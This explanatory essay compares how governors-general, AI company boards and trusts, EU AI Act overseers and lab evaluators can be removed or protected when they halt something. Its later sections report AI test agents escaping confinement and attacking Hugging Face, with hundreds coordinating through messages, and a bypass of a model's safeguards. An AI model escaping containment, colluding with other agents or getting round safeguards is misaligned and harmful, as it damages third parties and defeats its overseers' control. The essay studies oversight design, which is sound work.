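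- 14 April: The chief justice, Sir Albert Palmer, rules that Manele has acted unlawfully and gives him three days to convene parliament. PINA's *Constitutional bombshell* (2026) reports that Palmer also described the governor-general's residual powers as a last resort if Manele failed to act.
- 15 April: Kapu refuses again.
- 17 April: On the day the order expires, the Court of Appeal suspends it, citing "serious questions of constitutional significance", according to PINA's *Solomon Islands Court of Appeal stalls move to oust PM Manele* (2026).
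- 1 May: The Court of Appeal rejects the government's appeal and orders that parliament sit by 7 May.
- 7 May: Manele complies and loses the vote by 26 to 22.

International IDEA's *Prime Minister Manele ousted in confidence vote after lengthy standoff* (2026) reports that parliament elected Matthew Wale on 15 May to succeed Manele.

Kapu had secure tenure but did not intervene. In April he did not deny that he could. Staunton, a journalist for RNZ Pacific, quotes Kapu's letter to the opposition, in which he said he would convene parliament "at the appropriate date and time". Kapu wrote it while Manele still had two days to obey the court, and the suspension of the court's order then gave him a better reason to wait. His caution is easy to defend, and fear of recall can't explain it, because Manele could not have removed him.

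The law is a more likely explanation. The precedent Kapu relied on in March was apparently *Prime Minister v Governor General* (1999), a Solomon Islands Court of Appeal decision about events in 1998. The court's president, Sir Anthony Mason, had not yet spoken publicly about his conversations with Kerr. He noted that the framers of the Solomon Islands constitution wrote it after Whitlam's dismissal and tried to spell out what Australia had left vague. They listed the functions the governor-general could perform without advice, and summoning parliament was not among them. The governor-general could remove a prime minister only after an absolute majority of parliament had voted for the removal.

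Mason also thought the governor-general was poorly placed to judge who had a majority. Alliances in Solomon Islands shift quickly, and he called assessing them "a judgment which His Excellency is ill-equipped to make". The facts of the case supported him. In September 1998 the governor-general, Sir Moses Pitakaka, summoned parliament against the prime minister's advice because the government seemed to have lost its majority, but the motion of no confidence failed.

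Pitakaka is the best evidence that the removal rule does not determine how a holder behaves. He had the same protection as Kapu, and he intervened twice. The High Court of Solomon Islands' *Hilly v Governor General of Solomon Islands* (1994) describes the first occasion, three months into his term. The prime minister, Francis Billy Hilly, had admitted to Pitakaka that he no longer had a majority. The attorney-general advised Pitakaka that he could not dismiss Hilly. Two days later Pitakaka dismissed him anyway, by a warrant that the police commissioner delivered, and Hilly refused to go. The judge, Albert Palmer, who also ruled in 2026, found that the power to summon parliament did not let a governor-general dismiss a prime minister.

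Pitakaka was more open in 1998, when he invited the prime minister to Government House and handed him a letter announcing that parliament would meet a week later. So one secure governor-general first acted with almost no regard for legal advice and later gave proper notice, while another, Kapu, declined to act at all. By Kapu's time, the court had ruled against Pitakaka's second intervention, which gave any successor a good reason to stay out.

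Kapu may have been less independent than his tenure suggests. The Island Sun's *HEARING TODAY* lists him and Manele as appellants in the Court of Appeal, both represented by the attorney-general. In 1998 Pitakaka had his own lawyers, and the courts ordered the public to pay for them. A governor-general who shares a lawyer with the prime minister will struggle to get advice about acting against him. Kapu's first term ends in 2029, when parliament will decide whether he gets a second. A single non-renewable term would remove the pressure to please parliament.

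Waiting for the courts worked in 2026, but only narrowly. The opposition had 28 members in April and 26 votes in May, exactly the absolute majority it needed. Manele had survived earlier challenges by giving opponents ministerial posts, and winning over one more would have saved him. Eremae (2026), in *Court Showdown Ends In Defeat For AG, Parliament To Be Convened*, reports that the Court of Appeal also said it could not compel the governor-general to act outside the constitution's rules on advice, and put the duty on the prime minister instead. That solution is sensible when the prime minister obeys the court, as Manele did.

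### Australia's 1999 republic proposal

Australian republicans had to decide who could remove a president, since there would be no monarch to do it. The Parliament of Australia's *Constitution Alteration (Establishment of Republic) 1999* (1999) summarises the bill that went to a referendum in November 1999. Under the bill, the prime minister would have nominated a candidate with the opposition leader's support, and a two-thirds majority of parliament would have chosen the president.

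Removal would have been far easier, since the prime minister could have dismissed the president immediately by signing a document, without giving a reason. The prime minister would then have had 30 days to ask the House of Representatives to approve the dismissal, but the president would not have returned even if the House refused. The longest-serving state governor available would have filled in. The president would have kept the governor-general's reserve powers, including the power to dismiss the prime minister.

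Opponents argued that no other republic let a prime minister dismiss its president instantly, and that a president who could lose the job overnight would be the prime minister's puppet. Requiring the House's approval offered little protection, because the prime minister's party would normally control the vote and the president would already have gone by the time it was held.

The model's supporters replied that a prime minister could already have a governor-general recalled without asking the House, so the bill added a public vote in the House. They also pointed out that a prime minister could not install a friend, because an acting president would come from the states and a permanent successor would need opposition votes. Like Hamer, they worried about a holder whom nobody could stop.

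These are good replies to the charge that a prime minister would gain a puppet, but they do not deal with the race between president and prime minister to dismiss each other first. That race would have remained under the bill, without the palace to slow a removal. Either could have dismissed the other by signing a document. In the terms of the earlier model, a recall after a warning would have been almost certain to succeed. A president who expected trouble would have had even more reason than Kerr to give no warning.

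About 55 per cent of voters rejected the bill, and it failed in every state. The result does not show what voters thought of the removal rule, since some voted No because they wanted to elect the president themselves and others because they wanted to keep the Queen.

### Richard McGarvie's council

Richard McGarvie, a former judge and Governor of Victoria, offered a different model at the 1998 convention on the republic. He wanted the head of state's position to change as little as possible. A council of three would take over the monarch's part in appointments and dismissals. A formula in the constitution would select its members automatically, mainly from retired governors-general, governors and senior judges, so no government could pack the council. By constitutional convention, the council would have to follow the prime minister's advice.

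McGarvie thought a governor-general follows ministers' advice in ordinary times because of the threat of prompt dismissal. He feared that a president backed by two-thirds of parliament, or by the voters, would feel entitled to defy the government. His council was therefore meant to preserve the existing balance, including the short pause while three people met, asked questions and signed, and not to protect the holder. The convention's delegates preferred the model that went to the referendum, and critics disliked leaving the decision to a few unelected retired people.

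If a council could refuse a prime minister's request to recall a governor-general, the prime minister would no longer control recall. The council could still act within a day if a governor-general went badly wrong. Parish suggests something similar for a future republic, where two retired chief justices would rule on a prime minister's advice to dismiss the president.

It is hard to decide who can correct the council. If it wrongly kept a governor-general in office, three unelected people would in effect have decided who governed the country. It also would have been no help against Ghulam Mohammad unless it could act without a request, because by 1954 his prime minister did not dare to make one. A council that can start a removal itself can check the governor-general, but it is also a second body with an emergency power, and someone would have to decide how to remove its members.

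### The Irish president

Ireland solved much of the problem by protecting the holder from removal and giving the holder less to do. Its 1937 constitution replaced the kind of office McNeill had held with a president whom voters elect for seven years. The prime minister, or Taoiseach, cannot remove the president. To remove a president for misbehaviour, at least 30 members of one house of parliament must propose a charge, two-thirds of that house must adopt it, and two-thirds of the other house must find it proved after an investigation in which the president may be heard. A president can also be removed for permanent incapacity, which at least five judges of the Supreme Court must establish. Parliament has never impeached a president.

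The Irish president can't dismiss a Taoiseach. The president's two most important discretionary powers leave the decision to other people. One is to send a bill to the Supreme Court, where the judges rule on whether it is constitutional. The other is to refuse an election to a Taoiseach who has lost the support of the lower house, which leaves the decision to the existing members of parliament. No president has ever refused one.

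A president who is secure from dismissal can still resign under pressure. In 1976 Ireland's president, Cearbhall Ó Dálaigh, sent an emergency powers bill to the Supreme Court, which upheld it. The defence minister, Paddy Donegan, called him a "thundering disgrace" in front of soldiers. The Taoiseach, Liam Cosgrave, did not dismiss Donegan, and Ó Dálaigh resigned within days to protect the dignity of the presidency. The constitution had let him use his power openly without the government being able to stop him, but it could not make ministers treat him with respect afterwards.

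Solomon Islands similarly combines a secure governor-general with narrow powers. Only a vote of parliament can bring about an early dissolution, so the governor-general cannot use dissolution as Ghulam Mohammad did. Narrow powers also limit the harm a mistake can do. When Pitakaka misjudged the prime minister's majority in 1998, it led to a debate that the prime minister won. If Pitakaka had dismissed the prime minister instead, he would have removed a government that still had parliament's support.

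The bargain is harder to apply to Australia's problem with supply. Forcing a vote in the House would have achieved nothing in 1975, because Whitlam would have won it. The nearest equivalent is a power to order a general election while leaving the prime minister in office, so that voters rather than the governor-general decide who governs. Fraser had demanded an election and could hardly have gone on blocking the money to hold it. Combined with a short bar on recall after a written warning, this power would have let Kerr speak openly and made the soundness of his judgement matter much less. Like any rule about tenure, it would not have stopped someone backed by an army.

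| Design | Danger it reduces | Danger it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay before recall | A prime minister escapes dismissal by a quick recall | Prime ministers ask early; a departing governor-general keeps full powers |
| Recall paused after a written warning | Governors-general stay silent to protect themselves | Warnings issued only to block a recall |
| Removal only for cause | Recall for being inconvenient | Invented charges, or a long dispute while an abusive holder stays |
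| Two-thirds vote of parliament | Removal by the prime minister alone | A holder with the support of one-third cannot be removed, and may dissolve parliament first if the law allows it |
| Council that may refuse the prime minister | Recall to escape a justified dismissal | A few unelected people decide who governs |
| McGarvie's council, bound by advice | A holder who defies ministers in ordinary times | Little that is new; the race remains |
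| Parish's cross-party request | A recall that defeats a fair warning | A later prime minister disregards it; the advisers disagree or take too long |
| Instant dismissal, as in the 1999 bill | A president who abuses the office and will not leave | A faster race, with more reason for surprise |

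## Can an AI company's own board or trust stop it?

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning. No outsider had a legal right to remove those directors, so they were legally much more secure than Kerr had been. Within five days Altman was set to return, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him had agreed to leave the board.

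An operator is the company or public body that runs an AI system and decides who may intervene in it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both operators, and each has an internal body that is supposed to restrain the company when safety and profit conflict. The events of 2023 at OpenAI are the best-documented test of whether such a body can restrain a chief executive who resists it.

### What OpenAI's board could do in 2023

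OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later created a for-profit company to raise money but left the nonprofit's board in control. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people can) benefits humanity. They could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, and they chose their own successors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board and no vote on its members.

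Altman did have one way to get at the directors, because he was a director himself. The board had six members in November 2023:

- Altman
- Greg Brockman, the chairman and a co-founder
- Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and another co-founder
- Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora
- Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur

To get rid of one of them, Altman needed three votes besides his own. His opponents needed four votes to get rid of him.

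Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year. In a deposition on 1 October 2025 for fellow co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, he said he had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors left for unrelated reasons in 2023, which gave him that majority.

### From dismissal to reinstatement

- 16 November: Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley vote to dismiss Altman.
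- 17 November: They tell Altman by video call and announce that he was "not consistently candid" with the board. As Fortune (2023) reported, they made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft hears only minutes before the public does. Brockman, whom they have removed as chairman, resigns from the company.
- 18 November: Executives tell the directors that OpenAI will be destroyed unless Altman returns. That weekend the directors also discuss a merger with Anthropic, but the talks soon end.
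- 19 November: The directors replace Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch.
- 20 November: Microsoft offers jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees sign a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resign. Murati and Sutskever both sign it.
- 21 November: Late in the evening in San Francisco, OpenAI announces an agreement in principle for Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever leave the board. D'Angelo stays, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, join him.
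- 8 March 2024: Altman rejoins the board after an outside law firm completes a review of the dismissal.

### Why the directors gave no warning

Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley in an email that disappears after reading. He said under oath that he did not send it to Altman because, if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

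Toner had said much the same on a podcast in May 2024. She and her colleagues told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine the board as soon as he suspected anything.

Both of them were defending a decision that had gone badly, and fear of sabotage conveniently explains why they consulted so few people. But the disappearing email is evidence from the time, and Altman was trying to remove a director. In October 2023 Toner had published a paper that criticised OpenAI and compared it unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he discussed her departure with Altman and at one point supported it. By Toner's account, Altman misled other directors to push her out when they were already seriously discussing dismissing him.

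This was closer to a race to remove the other side first than anything in 1975. Altman had started looking for votes against Toner, while Whitlam, as far as anyone knows, only made pointed jokes about recalling Kerr.

The directors also had only the minimum majority, four votes out of six, and Sutskever publicly regretted his part three days after the announcement. If a warning had given Altman the weekend to persuade him, the vote might have been three against three. Given what they knew, the directors had good reason to fear losing their chance to remove Altman.

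Fear of Altman doesn't explain everything the directors left undone. Sutskever's memo suggested several people the board might question, but he knew of no director who had spoken to them. He had relied heavily on Murati for evidence, including her account of other people's conversations. Asked why he had not checked with the people concerned, he said it "didn't occur to me" and did not mention the risk of a leak. He thought the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

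The directors had other complaints besides the memo. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. According to Piedmont Exedra's coverage of the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, McCauley testified that people increasingly doubted whether the nonprofit board had meaningful oversight of the for-profit company, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

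### Altman's account and the outside review

Altman denies that he lied. At the trial, he blamed his dismissal on miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, The Mendocino Voice reported. In March 2024, he had conceded that he should have acted with more grace when he believed a former director was harming OpenAI. He did not name the director, but the description fits Toner.

The law firm WilmerHale conducted the outside review for Taylor and Summers. OpenAI published a summary but not the full report. The firm concluded that trust had broken down and that the directors had not acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products, the pace of its research or its finances. It found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him. It also found that they had moved quickly, without telling important partners, investigating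 fully or letting Altman answer the complaints, and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back, so there is reason for caution about the review they commissioned. But Sutskever, who had little cause to flatter them, testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence. The finding about motive is also narrower than it sounds, because directors who think they cannot trust a chief executive's reports about safety have a safety problem even if no particular product worries them.

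Even so, the directors were using their most drastic power over a person, not trying to stop an AI system. The case therefore shows only indirectly what would have happened if they had ordered the company to withhold a model.

### Why a lawful dismissal failed

Kerr and the OpenAI directors both kept their plans secret because they feared that the person they meant to dismiss would act first. Kerr's dismissal of Whitlam ended the contest, because Whitlam could no longer advise the Queen and public servants stopped taking his instructions. Altman also lost all his formal powers on 17 November, but he did not need them because his supporters could take the company's staff, and much of its value, elsewhere.

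They also acted quickly. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors had heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Employees had both personal and financial reasons to listen. A planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, would probably have collapsed without Altman. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, and its job offers to employees made their threat to leave together believable.

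In the earlier model of warning and surprise, a dismissal lasts if the governor-general gives no warning. At OpenAI, Altman's dismissal lasted less than a week. The directors had guarded against him acting before the vote but badly underestimated what he could do afterward. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

Secrecy made this worse, because the directors could not prepare Microsoft, win over senior staff or assemble a case they could publish without risking a leak. So they began Friday afternoon with hardly any allies and a one-line explanation. In 1932, Game had Lang's written refusal to show people. A written demand to Altman, such as one for accurate reports on safety reviews, would have given the directors something similar, but they might have lost Sutskever's vote before they could act.

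Gibbs in Rhodesia is in some ways a closer comparison than Kerr. Like OpenAI's board, he had the law on his side but nobody to carry out his decision. Rhodesia's officials kept working for Smith, though, whereas OpenAI's employees threatened to quit. When the executives told the directors that the company's destruction would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner answered, as Sutskever remembered it, that it would be consistent. Her answer makes sense for a nonprofit whose duty is to humanity. But a board prepared to lose the company must also be prepared for the fact that its staff and technology may move to a competitor, where the board has no authority.

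### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through a special class of shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for commitments.

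The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, sets out the main ones:

- The Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it may remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee may halt the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
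- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a reduction in its right to appoint directors.

The committee has a more useful power than the 2023 board had. It can stop a model without dismissing anyone, so using this power need not start a fight over who runs the company. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), even a coalition of advocacy groups opposed to the restructuring called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal.

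The committee's position is much less secure. Its powers come from a resolution the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024 and from a contract between the Foundation and the company. The agreement with California names Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as the first chair. It keeps the chair off the company's board but sets no term of office or grounds for removal. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the agreement doesn't require notice before the chair is replaced. Kolter has about as little protection from removal as a governor-general has under section 2 of the Australian Constitution.

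The people who could replace Kolter are mostly the people he is supposed to restrain. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by the same coalition, reports that in September 2026 every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Altman was one of them. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists conditions that gave the Foundation a year to find a second director who would stay off the company's board. With about a month left, it had not named one, and the two directors it had added in July served on both boards. A second such director would help Kolter only a little, because directors who sit on both boards would still have a large majority.

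The committee has used its authority. Kolter testified at the trial that it had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, that its requests for more information had held up other releases, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony partly answers a complaint from Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company, although the 2023 directors had tried to.

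But Kolter didn't say how long the delays were or what they cost. The lack of resistance may mean that the company accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee asks only for what the company will readily give, like the central banker who stops just short of provoking an override. Blocking the release of an important model while a competitor was about to release its own would be a much harder test of the committee's authority.

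In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their confined environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The power to halt a release would not have prevented this harm, because it happened during testing. The committee also oversees development and has a contractual right to approve the company's decisions on safety and security. But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how broadly it interprets "safety and security". Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee knew of the earlier warning signs.

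It might not have had the means to look for them. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no sign of staff assigned to help them. The company has to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, and if they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. That is a good rule, but nearly all the directors who would apply it also sit on the company's board. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

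Changing the structure would be harder than replacing Kolter. The company needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission or to create other shares that vote on directors. No shareholder can force the Foundation to give up its special shares, but the Foundation's own board could decide to. The agreement gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors but does not describe its power to remove them as "sole", so shareholders may also have a right to remove them. Even if shareholders removed every director, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

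### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put its check outside the board, in the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. They hold a single share, called Class T, which pays nothing but lets them elect and remove most of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the number of directors they elect was designed to grow over time.

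The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, therefore has no formal say in whether a trustee stays, but a trustee who wants another year needs the support of the others. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and one empty seat in October 2026. The chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health charity. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Ben Bernanke, who as chairman of the Federal Reserve held an office that politicians would like to control.

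The Trust cannot halt anything itself. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a model, they would have to persuade the directors to order it, or replace enough directors with people who would. They would have to do the same to dismiss the chief executive. The trustees do get advance notice of some decisions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the company's charter by a writer on the forum LessWrong.

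Working through directors can be slow. One of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board fell vacant in May 2026, and the trustees, the only people who could fill it, had still not done so in early October. Their appointees were then three of the six sitting directors, and under the charter then in force Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees would presumably move faster in an emergency, but they had already lost their working majority, which is their main source of power.

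Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with US regulators before the company sold shares to the public, says that a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president, receives one share with 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote. Investors therefore cannot outvote the founders, however many ordinary shares they buy. The founders' company also controls the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Anthropic completed the public share sale on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026).

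The founders' share does not let them pick the Trust's directors, so they cannot dismiss a majority of the board simply by voting, but they may be able to change the rules. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it described "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough majority of shareholders alter the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It justified them by saying that the design was experimental. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new structure similarly and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

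If that reading is right, the Trust and the chief executive can each threaten the other's position, though less directly than Kerr and Whitlam could. The trustees can appoint directors who would dismiss Amodei, and Amodei, with his co-founders and staff, can help to strip the trustees of their powers. Who would win might depend on who could act faster. If the trustees could replace directors in a day while a vote against the Trust took weeks, they would have an advantage like Kerr's and, like him, would be tempted to give no warning.

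The most interesting difference from OpenAI in 2023 is the employees' role. OpenAI's staff defeated their board by threatening to leave, which put the whole company at risk. Anthropic has created a class of employee shares that carry votes only on certain limited matters. If those matters include the Trust's powers, employees could defeat the trustees by voting, without threatening to leave. This is more orderly, but it also makes opposing the Trust less risky for employees, whose jobs and savings depend on the company that the Trust might want to slow down.

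So far, the trustees have publicly used only their power to appoint directors. In April 2026, for example, they appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to the board. They have not publicly removed a director or blocked a model. They may have influenced decisions in private, since the directors know who elected them, but outsiders cannot measure this. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety, and the trustees' careers partly support this view.

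The balance may shift as the founders leave. Their special share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the group for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry. Until then, if Mowshowitz is right, the trustees are safest when the founders and employees disagree, and weakest against a chief executive backed by both, as Altman was backed by nearly all his staff in 2023.

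## Who else could stop an AI system, and could its operator remove them?

The directors and trustees who can restrain an AI company are a long way from the system itself. Employees who watch it work are much closer, and outside evaluators and governments may also have reason to intervene. An override is a human's power to halt an AI system or reverse its decision. To be useful, it requires:

- Legal authority: a law, contract or instruction entitles the holder to stop the system.
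- Technical access: the holder can actually make it stop.
- Protection from reprisal: the holder will not lose a job, a contract or the override itself for having used it.

Kerr could act on his signature alone, and officials obeyed it, but he had no protection against recall. Gibbs in Rhodesia had authority and secure tenure, but nobody carried out his decision.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people can intervene only if they understand that something is wrong and have enough control to change it. They warn that badly designed oversight gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". In one of their examples, a radiologist can correct the reports of a hospital tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans.

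Someone who meets all three requirements may still do nothing. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident that February at a Massachusetts transit station, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Anyone present could have pressed the marked stop button without risking their job. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later.

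### Employees who oversee a system

The European Union's AI Act is meant to give employees a practical way to override AI systems. Most of its obligations apply only to high-risk systems, which include some systems used in education and the courts, and safety components of regulated products. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that buys the scanning tool is a deployer, and also the operator in the sense used here.

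The provider must give overseers a way to stop the system. Paragraph 4(e) of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it safely to a halt. Paragraph 4(d) covers smaller interventions, such as disregarding or reversing a single output.

The deployer chooses the overseers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to have the "necessary competence, training and authority" and requires the deployer to support them, but it also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities. If the deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

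These duties do not apply yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the listed areas of use.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products.
- 2 August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities. Other systems already in use before the rules start will be covered only if their design changes significantly.

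Once the rules apply, an overseer should have technical access and some legal authority. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions reprisal. Neither expressly forbids an employer from moving a radiologist to other duties after she stops the scanning tool on a busy night and turns out to be wrong.

She could argue that the word "authority" already protects her, because a hospital that punishes people for using the stop button has not given them authority to use it. She could also point to the hospital's duty to suspend a risky system. A court might accept either argument, but she has to decide whether to press the button long before any court rules.

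Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius report in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that a leaked draft of the Act would have ensured that overseers could decline to use a system "without any reason to fear negative consequences". The formal proposal left out this guarantee and stressed the deployer's discretion instead.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) finds a related gap in Article 14, which makes providers help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The deployer, however, controls some of the causes of this bias, including motivation and how work is organised. Fear of reprisal would presumably make the bias worse, since an employee who agrees with the machine rarely has to explain why.

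Many newer systems may fall outside these rules. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are not necessarily high-risk under the Act. They describe an agent that Anthropic put in charge of a small office shop, where it sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver goods in person. Running a shop does not obviously fit any of the Act's high-risk areas. Even where the Act applies, they doubt that its approach to oversight suits systems meant to work largely without people.

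An engineer could have firm legal protection for reporting a danger to the authorities but much less for halting the system herself. According to Perez, California and Connecticut forbid developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The EU's general whistleblower law covers reports of breaches of the AI Act.

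### The data protection officer

EU law gives another internal watchdog, the data protection officer, much stronger protection. Many organisations that handle personal data must appoint one to advise them on data protection law and monitor whether they follow it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as quoted in the EU Court of Justice's *X-FAB Dresden* judgment (2023), bars the organisation from instructing the officer on how to carry out these tasks and from dismissing or penalising the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

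National law can go further. German law requires just cause for removing a data protection officer, even when the reason has nothing to do with the officer's tasks. SCL's *CJEU rules on dismissal of a data protection officer under the GDPR* explains that the court accepted this in principle. According to a commentary published by Mondaq, however, national rules may not keep an officer in post who is no longer qualified or does not do the job.

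In practice the protection may be modest. Chambers reports a Brussels case in which the employer lost because it could not prove that a dismissal was unconnected with the officer's role. The court awarded three months' salary, which was all the officer had asked for. If awards were usually that small, a large company could easily afford to dismiss an officer who obstructed its plans. Requiring the employer to prove its reasons may help an officer more than the money does.

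The comparison with an AI overseer is also limited, because a data protection officer cannot switch anything off. EU law strongly protects the officer, who mainly advises, but gives no comparable protection to the overseer, who can stop the system. There is reason to be more cautious about protecting the overseer, whose mistake could halt a hospital department within seconds. That risk is a reason to let the hospital remove overseers who repeatedly stop a sound system, but it does not justify punishing one who stops it once in good faith. A version of the GDPR rule, added to Article 26, could make that distinction.

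### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside the leading AI companies, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Perez reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, and that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the arrangement.

These evaluators would know a great deal but could not halt anything themselves. They would also work under a contract that the company could decline to renew. A company that expelled its evaluators just before a major release would look as if it had something to hide, which gives them some protection, much as political embarrassment protects a governor-general. But an evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to soften criticism long before anyone threatens to end the current one.

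Their work may also come too late to stop anything. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, researchers from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research investigated. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 had joined the attack. Their report came out five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, when the attack was long over. It corrected the first account, which had described a single system going astray.

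In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would require evaluators inside the labs. He also called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

A legal requirement would prevent a company from sending all evaluators away, but a company that could choose among approved firms might still replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one. The rules on who appoints and pays the evaluators would therefore matter as much as the rules on access.

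Existing schemes do not go that far. Perez describes a Connecticut pilot, due to run from 2027 to 2030, in which up to five approved organisations may assess AI models, but only from companies that agree to take part. An EU scientific panel can issue an alert about a dangerous model but needs the European Commission's help to compel access.

### Two Anthropic models, June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without any law designed for the purpose. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with automatic filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use it.

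On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to an Axios headline cited by Perez, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass Fable's safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide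 again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Anthropic could not dismiss the Commerce Department, so the department was as secure against the company as Game had been against Lang. Fear of removal therefore cannot explain why it gave so little notice. Fear of misuse might, because people would learn from a long public warning that the model had a weakness they could exploit while it was still online. Protecting the holder of a stop power from dismissal does not remove that risk to the public.

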